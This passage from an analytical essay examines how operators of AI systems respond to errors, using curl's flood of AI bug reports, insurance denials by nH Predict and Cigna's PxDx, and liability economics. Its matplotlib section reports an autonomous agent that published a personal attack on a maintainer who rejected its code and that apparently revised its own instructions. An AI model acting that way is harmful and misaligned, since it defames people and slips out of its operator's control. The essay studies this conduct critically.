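Many senders were probably not calculating this carefully. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that the project had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. Someone whose reports never succeed loses even the $2. But people also buy lottery tickets at bad odds, and LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports Stenberg's view that senders labeled every report critical because they dreamed of a payout. He suspected that AI had misled some senders and that others were exaggerating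 their findings in bad faith, but the maintainers had to do the same checking either way.

### Rules, bans and the end of the rewards

Before 2025, more than 15 percent of the reports to curl were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Stenberg blamed AI slop, but also said that researchers might already have found the easiest flaws. At 5 percent, the team had to work through 19 false reports for every real one. At six hours per report, that takes 114 hours, compared with about 34 hours at 15 percent.

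The maintainers first tried to deter careless reports. They required everyone to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it, according to LWN. They banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports, and it too has little effect on someone who can switch to a new name.

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, also adopted rules in 2025. Its security team allows AI but requires senders to disclose which tools they used and what for, to verify that the flaw is real and reproducible, and to avoid invented code or references to features that don't exist. The team closes reports that look like unchecked AI output without replying, and may ban people who keep sending them. This policy saves the team from arguing with senders, but someone still has to read each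 report closely enough to judge it. As at curl, a ban does little if the sender can start again under another name.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who was dealing with worthless AI-generated code, created Vouch, a system in which nobody can contribute to a project until an existing contributor vouches for them (Willison, 2026). Under that rule, a spammer gains little from a second account, but a capable newcomer who knows nobody on the project also has to find someone to vouch for them.

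Automatic tests can protect maintainers without shutting anyone out. While false security reports were overwhelming curl, Stenberg said that careless code had not been a problem, because about 200 automated checks run on each proposed change before a person has to look at it. There was no similar test for written reports of flaws in curl.

In the week before December 20, 2025, people submitted twelve reports through HackerOne, and the team confirmed none of them. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the rewards had tempted people to "make up 'problems' in bad faith." In the worked example, ending the rewards turns the sender's profit of $5,550 into a loss of $200, which removes his financial reason to send reports, though he still has no reason to test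 them.

Money cannot fully explain the flood of reports to curl. According to HackerOne's figures, the number of reports to other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Stenberg did not know why curl had fared so much worse.

### Better reports, and more of them

Reports fell at first. On February 12, in his weekly email to curl's followers, Stenberg warned that the decline might be temporary, since the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some slop was still arriving. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1 but did not bring back the rewards.

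The reports then improved sharply. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that about 15 or 16 percent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although almost every report now showed signs of AI assistance. Slop was no longer a problem, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the number of unconfirmed reports rose too. The table shows what those figures imply for every 100 reports the team received in 2025.

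| | 2025 | Same length of time in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 200 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Fewer than 5 | About 31 |
| Not confirmed | More than 95 | About 169 |

Reports that the team did not confirm as vulnerabilities were less likely to waste its time than before. In one April week, the team confirmed one of seven reports as a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote that recent reports often described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which a project can also fix.

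How much of the improvement came from better AI is unclear, because the rewards ended just before it and careless senders may have left as a result. But AI tools were already finding real flaws while curl still paid for them. By mid-December 2025, according to Stenberg, AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that the project was preparing to announce. Seven months earlier, he had said that he had never seen a valid AI-assisted report. He also polled other maintainers on the social network Mastodon and found the same trend at dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, which the end of curl's rewards can't explain.

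The poll was informal, and nobody has followed the same senders over time. Better tools probably explain much of the change, though skilled researchers using AI may also have replaced careless people using AI. To the extent that the same kind of people are still sending reports, their greater accuracy is an example of spillover, because they never asked for better models.

Even strong models produced claims that people had to check. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Stenberg saying that Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities when it scanned curl in the spring of 2026. Stenberg counted only one as real, and it was of low severity. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and reported 22 issues. When Stenberg sent his weekly email, the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

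Accurate reports also make work for maintainers, who have to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, wrote in May that reports were arriving more than once a day, at four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The curl project then refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*).

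Users of curl gain from this work, because each confirmed flaw leads to a fix. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that in October the project brought forward a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to justify the earlier date. But people who send reports, even accurate ones, do not have to consider whether the team can keep up. Stenberg wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but he did not expect much to change.

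The project has since let one AI developer search for flaws directly. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how a fellow maintainer applied in late October 2026 for a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source code on its own machines and notifies the project of what it finds. Anthropic both develops and operates the scanner, and a stream of false alarms would embarrass it because maintainers know who sent them, whereas an anonymous reporter on HackerOne does not face that risk.

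### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The senders of the false curl reports at least decided to submit them. In February 2026, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give agents accounts and leave them running.

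Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. He wanted a new programmer to learn from it, and an AI agent would not learn from it in a way that helped the project. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

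The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping, and the agent linked to the post in the discussion of its code. It later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post without his reply. He spent hours that day writing his own account to protect his reputation.

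### What the operator told it, and when he stepped in

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. He said he had wanted to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, and called it a "social experiment." According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had told the agent to find projects, write code, submit it and check for replies, all on a schedule it set itself. He gave it little day-to-day guidance. His messages were mostly short questions about what it had fixed, or instructions such as "Respond how you want."

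The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. Nothing in it told the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck that the file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

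The operator may not have written the whole file. It included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and OpenClaw lets an agent do so while running. In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, the operator said he could not tell which model had added or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down." He assumed they had drifted after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to one another. If so, he was not reading the instructions his agent was following.

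The operator says he neither asked for the attack nor read it before it went up. When the agent told him about the negative reaction, he says he told it to act more professionally. He then let it run for six more days. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent wrote that after the attack its operator told it to work things out with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing." Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually bill. If the comment is accurate, the operator's correction was partly about his own costs. But the agent also said that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advised against trusting the comment.

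The operator could have switched the agent off, or required it to show him anything it wrote about a named person before publishing, although the agent argued in the same comment that an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. Either step would have taken a few minutes. He had little reason to do so, because he had no customers, nobody knew his name, and he could abandon the agent's accounts whenever he liked. Shambaugh suspects that the attention made the experiment more interesting to the operator. If so, the operator was no longer merely indifferent to the agent's bad behavior, because he was benefiting from it.

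If the operator is telling the truth, this is the clearest of the six cases in which an AI system did harm on its own while its operator had little reason to correct it. Nobody told the agent to treat a rejected contribution as a wrong against it, and it used a personal attack to try to get its code accepted.

The model developers also faced little commercial pressure. The operator switched among models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This made it harder for the companies to notice the problem and for the public to know which one to blame. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites, but that did not protect him from an agent running elsewhere.

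Ars Technica, a technology news site, made an error in the same affair and had much more to lose. Its article about the attack attributed quotations to Shambaugh that AI had made up. Within days, the site took the article down, admitted what had happened and apologized, and more than 1,300 readers commented on its statement. Shambaugh considered this an example of reputation working as it should. The site's readers, like those of the Chicago Sun-Times, knew whom to hold responsible.

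### What outsiders cannot verify

The account of how little the operator supervised his agent comes mostly from the operator himself, who has an interest in denying that he ordered the attack. He is anonymous and chose what to publish. Without complete records of his messages and every version of the personality file, outsiders cannot rule out that he prompted the post or later removed an incriminating line from that file.

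The best independent evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was clearly doing most of the work. But the pattern would look much the same if an operator had sent a single instruction to an agent that otherwise ran by itself. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that a person could easily have prompted it.

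Shambaugh eventually believed the operator's claim that the agent had probably acted on its own. His opinion carries some weight because he had more reason than most people to suspect malice, but he had much the same evidence as everyone else. If the operator did order the attack, the harm was intended and so was not an error in the sense used here. The failure would then lie with the operator, for using the models to harass a stranger, and with the models, for writing the post anyway.

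Shambaugh wants rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their operators and make the operators liable for what their agents do. Websites would have to enforce these rules. Liability would give operators a reason to read a post before their agent publishes it. The rules would be hardest to enforce against people who run open-weight models on their own computers and let their agents open accounts under invented names.

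## Insurance denials guided by an algorithm

Unlike the operator of the matplotlib agent, who had no customers and could disappear, a health insurer has millions of customers who know its name. But some errors can save it money, above all refusing to pay for care that a patient needs.

UnitedHealth Group is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. The government pays the companies a set amount for each member, and within limits they keep what they do not spend. One large expense is care after a hospital stay, such as weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. In July 2019, UnitedHealth hired naviHealth to manage this care, and it bought the company the next year for $2.5 billion.

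### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. That description comes from the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota. The software then estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to the hospital.

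Such an estimate describes what usually happened to similar people, which may not be what one patient needs. If half of them left within 17 days, the other half stayed longer. Some may have left because their insurer stopped paying, and the software would treat those departures as recoveries unless the developers corrected for that.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry.

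The plaintiffs say that nH Predict in effect made such decisions. Citing investigations by the health news site STAT, they allege that managers told staff to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the projected number of days, and disciplined or fired those who did not. For a 20-day projection, 1 percent is less than five hours. That target leaves staff almost no room for judgment if it applies to each patient, but more if it applies to the average across many patients.

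UnitedHealth denies this. It says naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide under Medicare's rules without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the estimates to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether she still needs to stay.

Even by the company's account, the software could influence denials. Coverage may end at each review, and an estimate that is too short may cause a review to happen earlier. A physician who then reads the file carefully can correct the error. But 122 physicians handle referrals from 2,000 coordinators, so catching errors depends largely on how long each physician spends on a case.

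### What the courts have decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two, both based on the contract. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company used an algorithm instead. These claims depend on whether staff or the algorithm made the decisions, so the case will not settle whether nH Predict is accurate.

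The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, how much the company expected to save on care after a hospital stay, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The order let UnitedHealth withhold the source code and underlying data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage. It cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals during the same years.

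The newest rulings are procedural. In *Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer on September 1 to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The defense matters because the plaintiffs calculate their losses from what members paid for their plans. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because they did not get the reviews they had paid for. If that theory succeeds for a large class, UnitedHealth could owe money even to members whose denials were correct.

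No court has yet certified a class (UnitedHealth Group, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 2027 as the target for the case to be ready for trial, more than five years after UnitedHealth stopped paying for Lokken's care. Three plaintiffs have died since April 2024.

### What two appeals say about 1,000 denials

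In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the algorithm has a 90 percent error rate, because they believe insurers or judges reverse that share of denials on appeal. They plead this "upon information and belief," a legal phrase for claims they think are true but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure appears to come from the whole market. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal.

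At that rate, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals. If both succeed, the other 998 unappealed denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 100 percent.

Two cases would be a tiny sample even if patients appealed at random. If only 30 percent of denials were wrong, two random appeals would both succeed 9 percent of the time. A million denials would produce 2,000 appeals, which is a large enough sample, but the bigger problem is that patients do not appeal at random. Those with a strong case, a persistent doctor or a lawyer in the family are more likely to try. The table shows how strong this selection would have to be to produce a 90 percent success rate, assuming that appeals always reach the right answer.

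| Wrong denials per 1,000 | How likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal, compared with others |
|---|---|
| 900 | Equally likely |
| 500 | 9 times as likely |
| 130 | 60 times as likely |

A ninefold difference is easy to believe, since people with weak cases have little reason to appeal. A sixtyfold difference is harder to believe, so a 90 percent success rate would be some evidence against a very low error rate. But appeals do not always reach the right answer. A doctor may send records that were missing from the first request, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. An insurer may give in because arguing costs more than paying. An appeal can also fail to correct an error. Lokken's family appealed and UnitedHealth never covered his later care, so counting only reversals as errors would classify his denial as correct.

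The 0.2 percent is also the wrong figure for these patients. The complaint takes it from a study of 2021 plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly serve people too young for Medicare. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of denied requests for advance approval in 2024 and won 80.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to about 115 appeals and 93 reversals. Nobody would challenge the other 885, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent.

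To narrow the range, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did so in a review summarized by APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association. Experts found that Medicare Advantage insurers were wrong in 13 percent of their refusals to approve care in advance and 18 percent of their refusals to pay. The review covered many insurers and all kinds of care, so it does not measure nH Predict's error rate, but it shows that the error rate among all denials can be far from the success rate among appeals.

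More recent figures seem at first to support the lawsuit. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. In June 2024, these companies refused 12 percent of requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals, including 97 percent of those issued by naviHealth. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed refusals.

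These figures concern patients seeking admission to a nursing facility, whereas Lokken was already in one. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's data. If so, the 97 percent reflects naviHealth's staff and procedures, not the software. naviHealth also refused 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, and the court accepted that it does not use nH Predict for either, so a company can evidently refuse a great deal of care without this algorithm. The three largest Medicare Advantage companies denied requests for both kinds of care at some of the highest rates, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

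Measuring nH Predict's own error rate would require comparing its estimates with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose care UnitedHealth approved. Nobody has published that comparison.

### Which errors an insurer has reason to correct

An insurer loses the price of care when it pays for treatment a patient does not need, but it saves that price when it refuses care she does need, unless she appeals successfully. At the inspector general's rates for nursing facilities, 18 percent of refusals lead to an appeal and 95 percent of appeals succeed, so the insurer ends up paying for the care in about 17 of every 100 refusals.

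| The insurer's error | Average effect on the insurer |
|---|---|
| Pays for $5,000 of care the patient did not need | Loses $5,000 |
| Refuses $5,000 of care the patient needed | Gains about $4,055 |

An insurer in this position would pay for a tool that finds unnecessary care, but it would lose money by using a tool that only prevented wrongful refusals, even if that tool were free. Because so few refusals are reversed, a regulator would have to fine the insurer about $23,700 per reversal to remove its gain from wrongful refusals.

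The real gain is probably smaller. Patients with good cases appeal more often than average, and a patient who goes home too soon may fall and return to the hospital at the insurer's expense. If a hospital stay costs $15,000, the gain disappears once 27 percent of wrongful refusals lead to one. So an insurer has a reason to avoid refusals that lead to hospital bills, and the software's estimate of readmission risk could help. The insurer has no such reason to avoid refusals whose costs fall on the patient's savings or on a spouse who gives up work to provide care. Plaintiffs in the Minnesota case paid up to $70,000 out of pocket, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

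UnitedHealth must have known about its reversals, since it made them itself, whereas the Pasco sheriff's office had almost no way to learn who did not belong on its list. An insurer that reverses 99.7 percent of appealed refusals has a steady supply of corrected cases and could use them to improve its first decisions. If the usual problem is missing paperwork, it could ask for the paperwork before refusing. UnitedHealth may have been doing some of this, but in June 2024 it was still reversing almost every refusal that was appealed.

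The incentive does not fully explain denial rates. The 19 companies earn money in the same way, yet their refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs without a profit, reviewed far fewer requests in 2024 but refused 22.5 percent of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. Programs that review only the most doubtful services will tend to refuse a larger share of requests.

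Comparisons between insurers have the same problem. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026) notes that UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate in 2024, at 12.8 percent, while Elevance Health denied 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so both companies issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

### Cigna's one-second reviews

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica described a much simpler system at Cigna, called PxDx. It checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on a bill as a reason for the test or treatment. When the two do not match, a company doctor can refuse payment for a whole batch of bills without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna answered that PxDx is not AI and that it speeds up payment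 for common, inexpensive services. Cigna also said that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment, but a patient whose claim is refused may still get the bill.

PxDx makes small claims worth refusing. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, ten minutes with a file costs $33, which is too much to spend on a $30 blood test. A 1.2-second review costs about 7 cents. Patients are also least likely to appeal when a small claim is denied, since the bill may not be worth an afternoon on the telephone. Cheap conversation has a similar effect in fraud, where it makes it profitable to pursue people who were previously not worth the trouble.

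Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether they can represent others in a class action. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave them until October 15 to ask for class certification and set a February 2027 deadline for the final brief. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit, according to Potter.

### What pushes insurers the other way

Appeals have the most visible benefit, reversing about 380,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, based on KFF's rates. Each reversal gets one patient care, often after a delay, but costs the insurer little more than the care it already owed. The complaint alleges that naviHealth sometimes requested new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, to start the process again.

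Regulators could also change the first decision. A 2024 federal rule makes insurers publish how often they deny requests, as MedCity News' *KFF* (2026) explains. The first results, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, combine all services into one rate, so a person choosing a plan cannot see how an insurer treats people who need a nursing facility. The inspector general also asked the agency that runs Medicare to address the problems behind the high reversal rate, but the agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

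One change suggests that outside scrutiny affected how UnitedHealth used the software. The company's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests two months after STAT's first investigation and one month after the government issued stricter rules on how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage. UnitedHealth gave no reason for the change in its filing, and the timing could be a coincidence.

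Employers choose the insurer for most working-age Americans with private coverage, and they can move thousands of customers to another insurer at once. But large employers usually pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire a company like Cigna to process them, so a wrongful denial saves the employer money too. It also annoys the employee, who may complain to the personnel department or come to work sick. An employer that values its staff will take these problems into account, but one that wants the lowest bill may choose a company because of its high denial rate.

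Concern for their reputation has led insurers to promise changes. In a KFF poll, 73 percent of patients called delays and denials by insurers a major problem, and in June 2025 the large Medicare Advantage insurers pledged to make advance approval easier. In 2024, naviHealth was renamed Home & Community Care, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Yet in that year, the first full one after STAT's investigations and the lawsuit, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests, up from about 6.4 percent in 2023. Bad publicity may have limited the increase, but it did not lower the denial rate.

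Customers would also have trouble punishing an insurer by leaving. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* finds that 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require advance approval for a skilled nursing facility. Most people choose a plan while they are well, and those who discover how it treats the seriously ill would struggle to shop for another.

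### Medicare's experiment with paying for savings

Traditional Medicare has required advance approval for few services. According to KFF, the government began testing wider use of advance approval in six states on January 1, 2026, through a pilot called WISeR. Technology companies screen the requests with the help of AI. The pilot covers services where officials suspect waste, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. The companies receive a share of the spending their screening prevents.

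Suppose that share is 10 percent. A company then earns $2,000 if it refuses a $20,000 procedure and nothing if it approves it. It earns the same amount from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one unless someone catches the mistake. The company also has one less reason than an insurer to avoid wrongful refusals, because Medicare pays the hospital bill if the patient gets worse.

The pilot's designers included safeguards against some of this. A licensed clinician has to make every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, the companies' pay depends partly on measures of quality, and emergency care is excluded. Critics, including Democrats in Congress who introduced a bill to end the pilot, object that the companies still profit from refusals. How well the safeguards work will depend largely on whether doctors keep resubmitting. If they do, the company earns nothing from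 a wrongful refusal and has to review the request again, but if they give up, the refusal counts as money saved.

A fall in spending would not show that the pilot works, since refusing needed care also lowers spending. Experts would have to check a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, as the inspector general's experts did in 2022. They would also need to sample approvals, because the pilot may cover a good deal of care that patients do not need.

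## How the six cases compare

Like UnitedHealth, most operators in the other five cases have some errors they try to avoid and others they can ignore.

In the table below, a false positive is a harmless resident on the sheriff's list, a person face recognition misidentifies, a target who never pays the fraudster, a reader or recipient who gets false or useless material, a report of a nonexistent flaw, or needed care an insurer refuses. A false negative is the corresponding miss, such as a real flaw that nobody reports.

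| Case | Operator's aim | Who bears false positives | Who bears false negatives | Operator's cost per error | Can victims see the error and identify the operator? | What changed the operator's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasco County's list | Less burglary; for some deputies, making people move away | Residents and their families | Victims of crimes the office failed to predict | Close to zero while the program ran | They knew the office but could not see the list | A lawsuit, which won a promise not to resume |
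| Face scans and warnings in Maine | Arrests; for some agents, fewer people filming | People the app misidentifies | ICE, which misses an arrest | Above zero for arrests, about zero for threats | They know the agency but not what its agents recorded | Nothing clearly; ICE says it told the agents to stop |
| Bulk fraud | Payments from victims | The fraudster and the targets who never pay | The fraudster | Above zero for wasted conversations, zero for harm to others | They may see the fraud but rarely learn who is behind it | Little; a banned fraudster can switch models |
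| Spam and pages made for advertising | Sales or ad views | Recipients and readers | The operator, who misses a buyer | About zero, or below zero if a false story draws readers | Some notice, but many owners are hidden | Filters and blocked ads, often toward better disguise |
| AI bug reports and code | Rewards, or an experiment | Maintainers | Users of the software | About zero | Maintainers see it after hours of work, but may know only a username | The end of curl's rewards, and better models |
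| Insurance denials | Lower spending on care | Patients | The insurer | Below zero for refusing needed care, above zero for paying for unneeded care | They know the insurer but not what part the software played | Possibly press coverage and new federal rules |

The operator whose agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer comes closest to being indifferent to every error, though even he may have cared about the cost of its tokens. The others correct the errors that waste their money or time. Fraud teams drop targets who will not pay, and the AutoBait group asked for accurate quiz questions. The commercial argument describes this behavior correctly. But the errors that hurt third parties are mostly different ones, and an operator can reduce the errors that waste its own money or time without reducing those that hurt others.

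Making errors visible is not enough to give operators a reason to fix them. UnitedHealth knows about every refusal it reverses, and curl's maintainers could prove that a report was false, but neither fact hurt the operator much. An error hurts an operator only if people can detect it, trace it to the operator and make the operator bear the loss. At least one of these conditions was missing or weak in each case.

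### Products that fail their buyer

Some AI systems make errors because they do not work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who debate the dangers of AI too often assume that deployed systems do what their sellers promise. They searched a database of more than 800 incidents, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had faulty designs, broke down in use or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

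Many such failures hurt the buyer. The startup ScaleFactor sold small businesses AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand, and some customers received books full of errors. The cancer center MD Anderson canceled its contracts for IBM's Watson system after spending $62 million without results. These buyers lost a lot from errors and wanted products that worked, but they could not tell beforehand that these would fail. Testing and honest advertising help with that problem, and buyers have good reason to want both. Raji and colleagues call functionality "a safety risk aligned with profit-oriented goals."

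A buyer's actions after learning of the errors help distinguish a disappointed buyer from an indifferent operator. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. Indiana's governor stuck with a $1.4 billion welfare automation project that led to a 54 percent increase in denied applications. Raji and colleagues treat both as examples of AI that does not work, but an official who wants to look modern or spend less on welfare may have got what he wanted. They acknowledge that public agencies can adopt AI as a symbol of progress or a smokescreen.

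Pasco County's list may illustrate both problems. Raji and colleagues consider crime prediction practically impossible because nobody has accurate data on when and where crimes occur. If they are right, no supplier could have sold the sheriff an accurate list. But Los Angeles and Chicago gave up similar programs, while the Pasco sheriff's office was still defending its own in 2020. Buyers will avoid many failures of this kind with today's far more capable models, but better models do not give an operator who was content with the errors a reason to pay for accuracy.

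### Liability and operators who cannot pay

Liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, can lead an operator to make fewer errors, use the system less, or make the errors harder to find or trace.

Liability works best against operators that can be found and have money, such as the sheriff and the insurers. In Pasco it ended the activity without improving how the sheriff chose people. He promised only to stop, and the federal court can enforce that promise, as Wilson notes. Liability also gives operators a reason to withhold evidence from possible plaintiffs. Whatever its motive, the sheriff's office withheld documents about the program, and a Florida appeals court ruled that this violated the state's public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case.

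People can sometimes sue the maker of a faulty product even if they never bought or used it. This could help someone misidentified by face recognition. But according to Raji and colleagues, defective software had never led to a products liability verdict as of 2022.

Liability loses much of its force when the person responsible has little money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out why. Let x be the cost of the care someone takes, p(x) the chance that he causes harm, and L the size of the harm. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

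x + p(x) × L

If his assets, y, are smaller than L, he can lose only y, so a person who cares only about his average cost minimizes

x + p(x) × y

Someone with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 judgment like one for $30,000. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10 to 5 percent. It prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. If he has to pay for any harm he causes, his expected cost is $3,000 without the precaution and $3,500 with it, so he skips it. A negligence rule, under which he owes nothing if he took proper care, works better because spending $2,000 on the precaution then removes the whole $3,000 expected cost. With less than $20,000 in assets, he would skip it under either rule.

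Shavell's model covers people who cannot pay. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, argues for treating people who cannot be found ("disappearing defendants") as a separate problem. A fraudster who writes to strangers in bulk often belongs to both groups. Suppose one fraud in 1,000 leads to a judgment, and each victim loses $1,000. He then expects to pay $1 per fraud, against a gain of $900 in the earlier example. Courts could in theory make up for the low odds of catching him by multiplying the damages by 1,000, to $1 million. But if he owns only $30,000, his expected loss is still only $30 per fraud.

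Prison can deter people who have no assets, but the police still have to find them. Shavell also considers extending liability to others who have money and some control over the injurer. For fraud, these could be banks, payment companies and AI developers. A bank can stop a suspicious payment, as Thomas Gan's did. If AI developers were liable, they might refuse many honest requests along with the fraudulent ones.

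Another approach is to require people to hold a minimum amount of money or liability insurance before they do something risky. A fraudster would ignore such a rule, but a site like GitHub could demand proof of insurance before it admits an AI agent. An insurer that can observe how closely someone supervises an agent can charge careless operators more. If it can't, insurance gives operators less reason to be careful, because someone else pays the damages, as a risk fund did for the Pasco sheriff. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that these requirements can also keep out people with few assets, which here would include many hobbyists.

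### Refunds and deposits

A refund can make an operator pay for an error without anyone proving how much harm it did, but only if the victim was a customer. Warranty law gives buyers of faulty products roughly the value of the sale and does little for people who didn't buy them. The insurers' members are the clearest example among the six cases of people who both pay the operator and suffer from its errors. The Minnesota plaintiffs claim that members overpaid for their plans, which amounts to demanding a partial refund. The advantage of this claim is that the total would not depend on how many patients appealed.

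Advertisers could also demand refunds when their ads appear beside false stories. In the earlier example, a page with 1,000 visitors brings its owner $56, and checking the article costs $20. If every unchecked article contains something false, checking saves the owner money once advertisers get refunds on more than about 36 percent of those articles. But if advertisers demand refunds because AI wrote the page, the owner will do better by hiding the AI's role.

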